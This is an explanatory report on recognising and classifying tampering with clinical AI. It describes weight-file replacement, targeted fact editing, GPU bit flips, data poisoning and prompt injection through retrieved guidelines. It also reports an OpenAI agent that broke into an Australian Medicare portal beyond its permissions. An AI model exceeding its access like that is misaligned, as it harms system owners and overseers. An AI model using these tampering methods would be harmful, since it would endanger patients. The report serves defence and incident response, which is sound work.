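# Cyber incidents that alter clinical AI: recognising, judging and reporting tampering with models and their inputs

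## The parts of a clinical AI system and who is responsible for them

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to find suspicious areas on scans, warn when patients are getting worse, draft notes and suggest treatment. A clinical AI system consists of a trained model and the data feeds, software and displays through which it informs care. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Clinics also use AI tools that the FDA has not authorised, including general-purpose language models.

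A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called model weights, that are stored in a file. During training, software runs the calculation on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the trained model on a new patient, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. The inference pipeline is every step from capturing the patient's data to showing a clinician the result. That result is a clinical output if it can influence care, whether it is a score, a mark on an image or a paragraph of text.

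Several organisations usually share the work of building and running a clinical AI system. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for a medical device, including software sold as one. It may have trained the model itself or licensed it from a model supplier. A cloud host may own the computers the model runs on. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on patients. A hospital that builds its own model also takes on much of the other parties' work.

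### One mammogram, from scanner to radiologist

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The scanner saves each image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the pixels and a header with the woman's identity, the side and view, and the machine's settings. The file goes to the image archive, where viewers and other programs get their copies.

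One copy goes to the AI application, which runs on a server in the hospital or at a cloud host. The software first preprocesses the image. It might crop away the empty background, shrink the image to the size the model requires and rescale the brightness so that images from different scanners look alike. A fault at this step can change what the model receives without affecting the archived image, and radiologists don't normally see the processed version.

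The model then combines the pixel values with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a number, say between 0 and 1, often with the location of the suspicious area. A separate setting, the decision threshold, determines whether that number counts as a finding. An image that scores 0.45 is marked if the threshold is 0.40 but not if it is 0.50, so changing one line in a configuration file can affect the output as much as changing millions of weights.

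Display software draws the mark or moves the examination up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The table sets out a typical division of responsibility. Contracts and local law move the lines.

| Step | What the system keeps | Who can change it | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Images, headers, machine settings | Radiographers, service engineers | Scanner manufacturer for the machine; hospital for its use and upkeep |
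| Image archive | Original images, returned AI results, access logs | Archive administrators; any connected system with write access | Hospital; archive vendor for the software; cloud host for off-site machines |
| Preprocessing | Code and settings, often only a temporary copy of the processed image | AI manufacturer, through updates; server administrators | AI manufacturer for the code; whoever runs the server for access to it |
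| Model | Weights file, version number | AI manufacturer, through updates; anyone who can write to the file | AI manufacturer, even where a supplier trained the model |
| Decision threshold | One or more numbers in a settings file | AI manufacturer; on some products, hospital administrators | Manufacturer for the default; hospital for local changes |
| Display | Marks, scores, worklist order | Administrators of the viewer and worklist | Hospital and viewer vendor |
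| Radiologist | Signed report | The radiologist; administrators of the record system | Radiologist and hospital |

Manufacturers also change weights for legitimate reasons. The FDA generally expects a further submission when a manufacturer alters an authorised device, but the Congressional Research Service describes an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer sets out in advance which modifications it will make and how it will assess them, and can then make them without a new application. A weights file that differs from last year's therefore does not prove tampering. The investigator needs to check whether the manufacturer's release records account for the difference.

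### A screening programme in numbers

Take a hypothetical screening programme that reads 30,000 mammograms a year, one per woman. Six women in every 1,000 have cancer, which makes 180 women. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90:

- 30,000 × 0.006 = 180 women with cancer
- 180 × 0.90 = 162 whom the model flags
- 180 − 162 = 18 whom it does not flag

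Each percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 1.8 cancers a year. How many of the 18 missed cancers a radiologist still finds depends on how the programme uses the model. Sensitivity also doesn't count false alarms among the 29,820 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold generally catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

The figure of 0.90 applies to the whole pipeline, with one set of weights, one version of the preprocessing, one threshold and one population of women. It is useful in an investigation only if somebody recorded it beforehand. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), a white paper from a coalition of American healthcare organisations, warns that a compromised system may be difficult to identify where nobody has set and tested performance criteria. Without such criteria it is also hard to tell an attack from drift,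 the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change. The council wants the manufacturer and hospital to agree on specific performance expectations, with confidence intervals. That advice is pressing in the example because the numbers are small. The system processes about 15 cancers a month, and the model normally fails to flag one or two.

### One clinical note, through a language model

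Suppose a physician asks an assistant built on a language model to summarise a patient's notes and list treatment options for kidney disease. The path is less orderly than the mammogram's because the software builds a new input for the model with each request. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes the parts of a representative hospital assistant of this kind.

The physician types into a web application, which manages the login and the session. A healthcare platform supplies the patient's record. An orchestrator, the program that controls which steps run and in what order, sits between these and the model. Its task planner holds the workflow and the prompt templates, its task executor calls other tools, and its data pipeline keeps intermediate results. External resources such as translation services and clinical knowledge bases add material. The language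 model receives the assembled text and generates an answer, which the physician should check and edit before anything enters the record.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a store of guidelines or past notes for passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input, alongside the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model's weights stay the same, but replacing one guideline in the store can change the answer for every patient whose question brings up that guideline. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that many of these applications give the model instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore act as a command.

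Different organisations may control different parts of this path. The hospital normally governs the patient record and decides who may write to it. The application's developer, which may be the hospital itself, controls the orchestrator, the templates and the system prompt. Whoever edits the guideline library can change what the model looks up, and that editor may be a publisher with no contract with the hospital. A cloud host is responsible for its machines and the access controls it operates, while its customer decides what rights each staff account has. NIST observe that different organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application development for generative AI, more so than for older predictive models.

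Hospitals often have no access to a model's weights. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, neither the hospital nor the application developer has a file to inspect, and the supplier can replace the model whenever it chooses. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 raises this problem, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) from Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes. Without those terms, an incident team may be unable to tell which model produced last month's notes.

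### Confidentiality, integrity, availability, and the word "poisoning"

Security engineers classify breaches by which of three properties fails. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the data or the weights. Integrity means that data, weights and software are as their owners left them, and that the system does what it is meant to do. Availability means that the system works when clinicians need it. The three attack goals that Nagaraja and Bahsi describe for the hospital assistant match these properties: leaking health records, interfering in medical procedures, and cutting off access. NIST calls confidentiality "privacy" and includes theft of information about a model under it.

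Changed clinical outputs are a failure of integrity, but failures of confidentiality and availability also matter to an investigator. A thief who copies the model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing any output, but may then be better able to prepare an attack on integrity. Ransomware that locks the image archive is primarily a failure of availability, but an attacker with enough access to encrypt the images may also have had enough to edit them.

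"Data poisoning", the most confusing of these terms, usually means planting false or malicious data where a model will learn from it. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and calls altering inputs after deployment "evasion". Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the fault stays in the model and can affect later patients whose own images are genuine. If someone alters a scan after deployment, only the result for that scan is affected, because the weights don't change.

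Other sources use "poisoning" more loosely. The Health Sector Coordinating Council defines "data input poisoning" as bad data in the training set, but lists evasion at the testing phase among its methods. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 draft, defines poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, which is broad enough to include a scan altered on its way to the model. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the word for attacks on the documents that a medical model looks up when answering.

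People generally call inference inputs "poisoned" if they were corrupt when the model used them. An incident record should also state where the corruption occurred, because the evidence and the repair both depend on it. Retraining a model won't remove a false guideline from the document store. If a model has already been trained on bad examples, restoring the archive from backup won't repair its weights.

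### When software is legally a medical device

Whether a tool has a manufacturer with legal duties depends on whether it is a device. In the United States that turns on what the software is for. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet to stay outside:

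1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

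The mammography model is a device because it fails the first condition. Software that tracks hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating is also a device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for the FDA (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The note assistant is harder to classify. Functions that summarise a patient's record or list treatment options for a physician can fall outside the definition if they meet all four conditions. An added sepsis alarm would be a device function, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning, so one product can contain both kinds of function. The European Union and the United Kingdom have their own definitions.

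General language models mostly fall outside device regulation because their suppliers offer them for general purposes, such as writing and programming. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (August paper, quoted by Innolitics). A company can build a regulated device on top of an unregulated model, but it is then responsible for the finished product. The August paper describes a possible scheme in which the model's supplier would file confidential information with the agency. Even then, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) report, device sponsors would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

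The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that two weeks later UpDoc announced a clearance for what it calls the first device software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics dates the clearance to December 2025 and describes a narrow product with a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

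The line between general and medical software is still unclear, however. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested two popular models and found that both readily gave decision support that would count as a device function. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's health chatbot, argues that a company cannot escape regulation just by saying that its product is not for diagnosis. That seems right as a reading of the law, but the commentary also complains that the FDA leaves chatbots unregulated in practice. The FDA's August paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invited comments until 19 October 2026 but proposed no change of policy, so it does not settle the matter either.

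This difference affects whom an incident team can turn to for help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maker of a device that can connect to the internet and has software open to attack must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's security, and must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. When a physician pastes a note into a general chatbot, there may be no device manufacturer to call, which leaves the hospital with its own logs and its contract with the supplier, if it has one. The hospital may not even know that the tool is in use. The Health Sector Coordinating Council noted in 2023 that most healthcare organisations could not easily list the new technologies they had.

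## Deciding whether an event is an unauthorised manipulation that could alter clinical outputs

An incident team has to classify an event before it knows much about it, and the official texts are only partly helpful. The FDA has listed threats to AI-enabled devices, the European Union's AI Act lists attacks that certain systems must withstand, and two NIST officials have presented a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. None of these texts defines an unauthorised manipulation that could alter clinical outputs.

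The NIST definition comes closest to describing unauthorised manipulation of clinical AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in a set of workshop slides titled *AI Incident Management*, borrow it from the playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US government and industry. It covers any event that "actually or imminently" and "without lawful authority" endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or of information stored on them. Their examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and the compromise of a cloud host. They put harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a model inventing facts, in a separate category. A hospital needs that distinction, because a false diagnosis in a note calls for a different investigation depending on whether the model made it up or someone planted text in the record.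 But the definition isn't about patient care, so theft of billing data from an AI system would also qualify. It is also provisional, as Raunak and Cihon were still asking in May 2026 whether existing guidance on incident response was sufficient.

### The FDA's list and Article 15

The FDA published its list of examples, which is not meant to be complete, in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025. The right-hand column below adds innocent causes that an investigator would have to rule out.

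| Threat | What an attacker does, in the FDA's account | Innocent causes of a similar finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Deliberately injects false or maliciously modified data | Mislabelled or duplicated records |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses forged or altered data to infer details of a model or replicate it | Heavy but legitimate use can look similar in the logs |
| Model evasion | Crafts or modifies an input so that the model misclassifies it | An unusual but genuine image |
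| Data leakage | Exploits a vulnerability to reach sensitive training or inference data | A badly configured server |
| Overfitting | Deliberately fits the model too closely to certain data, so that it copes badly with modified patient data | A common training fault |
| Model bias | Manipulates training data, exploits a known bias or plants a backdoor | Unrepresentative training data |
| Performance drift | Changes the distribution of the input data, perhaps slightly over time | New patients, equipment or clinical practice |

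Overfitting, bias and drift often develop in models without anyone's interference, so finding one of them is not evidence of an attack. The list also omits some of the simplest manipulations, such as editing a decision threshold or swapping a weights file on a server, although the draft does refer to integrity as a general security objective for devices. It also does not name prompt injection, which Blue Goat Cyber, a device-security firm, includes among the threats an AI submission should address.

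The draft guidance had apparently not been finalised by late October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, which covered the year to September, put the final version on its B-list of documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". In June, the Congressional Research Service mentioned final guidance on change control plans and on device cybersecurity, but none on this subject, and Blue Goat Cyber still called the text a draft on 22 October. Even without final guidance, FDA reviewers already question manufacturers about data poisoning and put detailed security questions even to makers of products that never connect to the internet, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. A hospital can therefore reasonably expect the maker of a recently reviewed device to have considered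 who could tamper with its training data.

The corresponding European rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "high-risk" AI systems, a category the AI Act defines elsewhere, to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

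Article 15 is more relevant here than the FDA's list because it mentions outputs directly. However, it is a rule for designing systems and doesn't define which events a hospital should count. The phrase "third parties" also leaves it unclear whether the article covers malicious employees. A separate paragraph of the article deals with errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws the same distinction in technical terms, between adversarial and non-adversarial factors, either of which can change outputs by affecting the model, its inputs or its training data. So an investigator who has traced a wrong output to the training data, for example, still has to find out whether anybody tampered with the data.

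### A working test

The four questions below synthesise these texts for practical use. They are not a legal standard, and no regulator has adopted them.

1. Did someone change or copy part of the clinical AI system, such as its weights, training data, inputs, settings or software?
2. Did they lack permission to do so from those responsible for that part?
3. Does that part lie on the path to a clinical output?
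4. Could the output change enough to alter a decision about a patient?

If all four answers are yes, the event counts as an unauthorised manipulation that could alter clinical outputs, even without proof that an output changed or a patient was harmed. How serious the harm might be and whether the event is a "serious incident" under a particular law are separate judgments.

The team may not be able to answer some questions at first, and it should keep the event open until it can. Suppose an intruder had write access for a week to the server that holds the model's weights, and the server has since overwritten its logs. The hospital has no evidence that the weights were changed, but it hasn't shown that they weren't. It could do so by comparing the weights file with a trusted copy from the manufacturer.

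Permission has to cover the particular change. A login that allows someone to edit a threshold doesn't authorise every edit, and someone other than its owner may be using it. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, found that 12 of the 44 threat groups, malware families and campaigns they studied used valid accounts, which leave log entries that look like a legitimate user's. If a log shows that an administrator's account changed a setting at 3 a.m., it identifies only the account, so someone has to ask the administrator whether they made the change.

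Besides the model, the path to a clinical output includes any guideline library that a language model retrieves text from, and the worklist software if its ordering affects how soon a radiologist opens an urgent scan. A billing server is normally outside the path, but if it has permission to write to the image archive, an intruder can use it to reach the path. The team should therefore trace which machines can write to which others.

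### What "could" demands

A workable reading of "could" in the fourth question is that someone can describe a specific route from the altered part to an output and from there to a decision, and that no working control is known to block it. The route has to be specific because, in a connected hospital, almost any intrusion can be imagined leading to a wrong diagnosis. The team doesn't need proof that an output changed, since it would have that proof only at the end of the investigation it is deciding whether to start.

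For example, suppose an attacker edits the preprocessing step so that mammograms reach the model darker than they should. The model's scores fall, and some images that would have scored just above the threshold are no longer marked. The edit therefore has a specific route to altering clinical outputs. If the software runs only preprocessing code that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, the altered code never runs and the event is a near miss.

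The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's word "imminently" poorly describes some attacks on models. A backdoor may remain in a model's weights for years without affecting anyone, because no input contains its trigger. That danger is hard to call imminent in the ordinary sense, but the backdoor could alter an output whenever the trigger appears.

How large a change must be to matter depends on how clinicians use the output. If software marks a mammogram finding only when its score reaches 0.40, a change from 0.12 to 0.15 has no effect on the marks, but a change from 0.39 to 0.41 adds one. Changes that don't cross the threshold still matter if radiologists see the score itself or if the software sorts the worklist by it. In a written summary, deleting the word "no" before "known allergies" may be enough.

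Averages can be misleading here. Take the hypothetical screening programme of 30,000 women, with 180 cancers a year and a sensitivity of 0.90, and suppose an attacker suppresses every mark for one small clinic that supplies 2% of the women:

- 30,000 × 0.02 = 600 women
- 600 × 0.006 = 3.6 cancers
- 3.6 × 0.90 = 3.24 cancers that the model would have flagged
- (162 − 3.24) ÷ 180 = 0.882, the programme's new sensitivity

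Sensitivity falls by 1.8 percentage points. With 180 cancers, chance typically moves the annual figure by about 2.2 points in either direction (the standard deviation, √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 180)). A yearly audit of the whole programme would therefore probably miss the attack, which would leave about three women with cancer without a mark each year. The team should answer the fourth question for the patients most exposed to the change.

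### Near misses and unexploited vulnerabilities

There is a good case for counting events in which nothing reached a patient. A blocked attempt reveals a route that someone has tried, and the next attempt may succeed. If few cases of harm are known, a hospital that studies only those will learn very little. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's definition includes imminent danger as well as damage, and Article 15 lists "model flaws" alongside attacks.

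The main objections to recording every unpatched flaw as an incident are the number of flaws and the difference between a flaw and actual tampering. Rahi and colleagues identified 679 vulnerabilities relevant to healthcare that attackers are confirmed to have exploited somewhere, and that count leaves out flaws with no confirmed exploitation. A hospital that opened an incident for each one would struggle to spot the few events that need a radiologist's attention the same day. An unpatched flaw makes tampering possible but doesn't show that it has happened, so a board couldn't use a register that mixes the two to see how often anyone has interfered with the hospital's models.

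It is sensible to separate near misses from vulnerabilities by whether somebody acted. If an attacker tried to replace a weights file and a control stopped it, the hospital should record a near miss and the control that worked. A flaw that nobody is known to have used belongs in the list of vulnerabilities to fix. But a flaw may have no known use only because nobody kept logs. If it gave outsiders write access to the model for six months and no records survive, the hospital can't tell whether the model was changed, and should treat the event as a suspected manipulation until a check of the files settles it.

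### Hard cases

| Event | Changed or copied? | Without permission? | On the path? | Could it alter a decision? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware that only stops a service | Changed | Yes | Yes | If a missing result looks like a normal one | Availability incident; check for edits |
| Stolen but unaltered model | Copied | Yes | Yes | Not through copying alone | Confidentiality breach |
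| Vendor's unannounced update | Changed | No, if the vendor released it | Yes | Yes | Suspected manipulation until the vendor confirms |
| Authorised employee's malicious change | Changed | Yes | Yes | Usually | Manipulation |
| Natural drift | Neither | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Safety problem |
| Red-team exercise | Often changed | No, within the agreed scope | If on the live system | If on the live system | Authorised test |
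| Medicare portal breach | Both | Yes | No, on public accounts | No | Security incident only |

Ransomware that stops an AI service normally leaves clinicians with no output, and they go back to working without it. Whether the attack counts as altering a clinical output depends on what the viewer shows. A radiologist who sees "AI result unavailable" knows to read the scan unaided, but an image without marks looks exactly like a negative result, so the attack has in effect changed a clinical output. The team should also check whether the attackers did anything besides encrypt files, because ransomware can interfere with equipment first. Rahi and colleagues describe EKANS, ransomware that shuts down industrial control processes before it encrypts the host's files.

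Model theft immediately counts as an AI cybersecurity incident under Raunak and Cihon's definition, but it isn't a manipulation. The hospital should still record it in case a later attack uses the copy. The team should also find out what access the thief had. If the account that read the weights file could also write to it, the team can't call the model unaltered until it has checked the file. Copying a model by querying it is harder to classify. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they classify distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) as misuse when the aim is an uncensored copy.

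An unannounced vendor update is probably the most common of these events. At first it looks the same as an attack, because the weights file has changed and nobody at the hospital knows why. If the manufacturer released the file, the change was authorised, because the manufacturer is responsible for the weights. It may still breach the contract or the manufacturer's own change control plan, since the Congressional Research Service notes that such plans include labelling or notification requirements. An attacker who had taken over the vendor's update server would produce the same evidence, so the hospital should confirm the release through another channel, such as a telephone call to a known contact, rather than rely on the update's own release note. If the vendor resets a threshold that the hospital had set for its own patients, and does so without the hospital's agreement, the change is unauthorised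 even if the vendor meant well, because the hospital is responsible for that threshold.

The official texts differ in how clearly they cover a malicious employee. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a technician with a valid login is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party, although hospital staff could be considered third parties from the manufacturer's point of view. The phrase "without lawful authority" avoids this argument because no hospital gives its staff authority to hide findings, and the working test counts the event for the same reason. An honest mistake within the employee's role, such as typing 0.50 for 0.05, is an error and belongs with other patient-safety events. An engineer who installs an unapproved model version to speed up a slow server has made an unauthorised change, regardless of motive.

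Drift alters outputs without anyone changing the system. The FDA's draft suggests that manufacturers who monitor performance also watch for corrupted inputs, such as missing values and duplicate records. A slow decline could still be an attack, because the draft also describes attackers who shift the input data slightly over time. Since "drift" describes a decline without explaining it, investigators should name a cause with a date, such as a new scanner in March or a laboratory's change of units, and check that the decline began then.

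In a red-team exercise, people look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. This isn't unauthorised manipulation as long as the testers stay within the agreed scope. If an altered scan from a test leaks into the live worklist, the hospital has a patient-safety event, and if the testers went beyond the scope, the event is also unauthorised. Only the target's owner can give permission, so a developer can authorise its own model to attack its own test machines, but not somebody else's website.

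OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, its models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, dates the Medicare breach to 19 June, although the prime minister gave the date as 18 July. Someone had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. OpenAI says the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or deleted data.

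So the agent both copied and changed something without permission. But the portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers and academics used, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Such statistics don't normally feed a score or recommendation for an individual patient, so on that description the event was a serious security breach that could not alter clinical outputs. If the agent had gained the same access to a server that supplied drug information to a prescribing assistant, the event would have counted as a manipulation that could alter clinical outputs until someone had checked every other file, even if the agent had left only a test file.

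The breach also shows how a mild label can delay a response. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. Information Age reports that nobody at the responsible agency, Services Australia, noticed it until the following afternoon, that staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and that the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The email described an intrusion that had already happened, and it might have reached the right people sooner if its subject line had said so.

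### What the public record holds

Attacks on healthcare organisations are common and often large. Rahi and colleagues cite 1,710 incidents recorded by the US health department in the year to October 2024, and the 2024 intrusion at the payment company Change Healthcare, which affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. But they report no actual attack on a clinical AI model, and they note that earlier threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

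Each of the 1,214 records in their paper, from 2017 to 2024, links an attacker, a piece of malware or a campaign to a technique that it uses, as catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK, a public reference work on attackers' behaviour. The records are not incidents, so the paper should not be read as a search that found no such attacks. The authors then connect these techniques to AI systems through ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE itself publishes the link for 33 techniques, and the rest are the authors' own inference, which they acknowledge is weaker. They argue that people who already break into hospitals could reach clinical AI by the same means. That is plausible, but it does not show how often they have done so. The figures also need care, since the paper puts techniques for avoiding detection at 15–20% of observed use in one place and at more than a quarter in another.

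Real cases might go undetected or unreported because altered outputs usually look like ordinary ones, and a radiologist who overrules a wrong mark has no particular reason to call the security team. Rahi and colleagues expect unauthorised access to a diagnostic model to have diffuse effects that show up as poorer decision support rather than as a visible system event. The FDA says users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when the process is highly automated, or when the output is a prognosis and different professionals see the patient later.

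Incidents can also take a long time to discover. Five campaigns that Rahi and colleagues examined lasted 517 days on average. They treat that figure as a minimum because campaigns enter the catalogue only after someone has publicly attributed them. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI had gone back through its own records. The government's inquiry was to examine why the country's security agencies had missed it.

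A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no manipulation has occurred, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose hospitals notice half of all manipulations, correctly identify a fifth of those as attacks, and make half of the identified attacks public. These rates are invented, but not absurd. The chance that any one case becomes public is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. If ten independent manipulations had occurred, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With sixty, it would be about 5%. On these assumptions, a complete absence of public reports would be decent evidence that dozens of manipulations hadn't occurred, but almost no evidence that a handful hadn't. A hospital with an unexplained change in its model's outputs shouldn't dismiss tampering just because nobody has reported a case before.

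## Recognising altered model weights and poisoned updates

Someone can tamper with a model by changing it after training or by interfering with the training itself. An investigator can detect a changed copy by comparing it with the manufacturer's original, usually through a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. This comparison cannot detect tampering in a model that learned from poisoned data, because the manufacturer's original is also compromised.

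| Route | Access the attacker needs | What changes | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the weights file | Write access to the AI server or to the system that delivers updates | Potentially every weight | A different hash, new file dates, often a shift in scores |
| Editing selected weights | A copy of the weights, and a way to put the edited copy into use | Part of the file | A different hash; ordinary accuracy tests may look normal |
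| Flipping bits in memory | Permission to run programs on the same graphics processor | The working copy, not the file | Sudden nonsense, memory errors or resets, while the file's hash still matches |
| Publishing a compromised model | An account on a download site, or control of the site | The model, before the hospital or vendor receives it | Often nothing; unexpected programs or network traffic if the file contains code |
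| Poisoning training data | The ability to add or edit images, records or web pages that a developer will collect | The weights, through normal training | Good test results, with odd errors in one group of patients or when a trigger appears |
| Poisoning a shared update | Control of one hospital in a joint training project | The model that all participants receive | One participant's update looks unusual, unless the attacker keeps it within the normal range |

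### Replaced files and edited facts

The simplest of these attacks is to overwrite the real weights file with a different one. The attacker needs no knowledge of AI, and the software loads the new file the next time it starts. Attackers can get the necessary access by ordinary means. Most of the 679 exploited vulnerabilities that Rahi and colleagues examined correspond to one technique, breaking in through internet-facing software.

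A careless replacement is fairly easy to spot. A file with the wrong structure won't load, and a model trained for another task will usually give scores with an obviously different spread. An outdated but genuine version of the same product is harder to notice because it works normally and may just be somewhat less sensitive. Logs should therefore record which version produced each result.

Targeted edits are even harder to recognise. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts in four open language models with roughly 6 to 8 billion weights each. Their method relies on some layers of a language model working a little like a lookup table. A phrase such as "insulin is a medication that treats" produces a list of numbers, called the key. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights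 to produce another list, called the value, which makes "hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar) likely to be the next word. Han and colleagues adjusted the matrix so that the same key led to "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar), which insulin makes worse.

A toy example shows why other answers can survive such an edit. Suppose the key for insulin is (1, 0), the key for aspirin is (0, 1), and the matrix has two rows:

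- Before the edit, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Insulin gives the value (1, 0) and aspirin gives (0, 1).
- After the edit, the rows are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Insulin gives (−1, 0) and aspirin still gives (0, 1).

The value for insulin has reversed and the value for aspirin has not changed. Real keys have thousands of entries and overlap somewhat, so the method searches for the correction that changes the other values least.

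Each edit changed about 1.1% of the model's weights, some 66 million of 6 billion, all in one matrix. Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false statements with 5,125 prompts, some reworded or set in a different context. The edits made the false completions much more likely and the true ones less likely, even when the wording changed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change, so a hospital that checked only the general quality of the model's writing would have passed the altered model.

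In a separate test, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination and used them to alter one of the models, Llama-3 8B. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. This figure includes all changed answers, not only new errors. It also doesn't measure the effect on unrelated answers, because the false statements targeted the same questions used in the test. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently.

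An investigator who has a clean copy of the model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy. If only one matrix differs, and the rows of the difference are all multiples of one another, the change matches the pattern left by a single edit of this kind. Several edits to the same matrix leave a more complex pattern. Some legitimate methods of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) also produce differences with a simple structure.

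### Bit flips in a graphics processor's memory

When software starts a model, it copies the weights from disk into memory, often that of a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the calculation. An attacker can alter this working copy without changing the file on disk. One method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from nearby rows, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

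Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this for the first time on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000, and found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested. One flip can be enough because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the fraction. For a typical small weight the top exponent bit is 0, and turning it into a 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶:

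- 0.05 × 65,536 ≈ 3,277

A weight that large overwhelms the rest of the calculation. A flip in this position cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other networks did about as badly. Two flips that landed in the fraction had almost no effect. Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result, although eight attempts were usually enough. The networks were classifying everyday photographs, but ResNet and DenseNet, another family they tested, are also common in medical imaging. The same mechanism should therefore apply there, even if the exact figures differ.

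A clinic that looked at the model's output every day would be likely to notice damage on this scale, but could miss it more easily if the software marks nothing, and gives no warning, when scores are too low. The file's hash would still match, and restarting the software would load a clean copy, which repairs the fault but destroys the evidence. An incident team that suspects memory tampering should take the model out of use, then save the memory contents and hardware error logs before restarting anything.

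The attacker must run programs on the same GPU as the victim, so a cloud host that lets customers take turns on one card is more exposed than a hospital with its own machine. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error correction was off. This feature stores extra bits so that the hardware can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. The researchers found no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but were not certain why.

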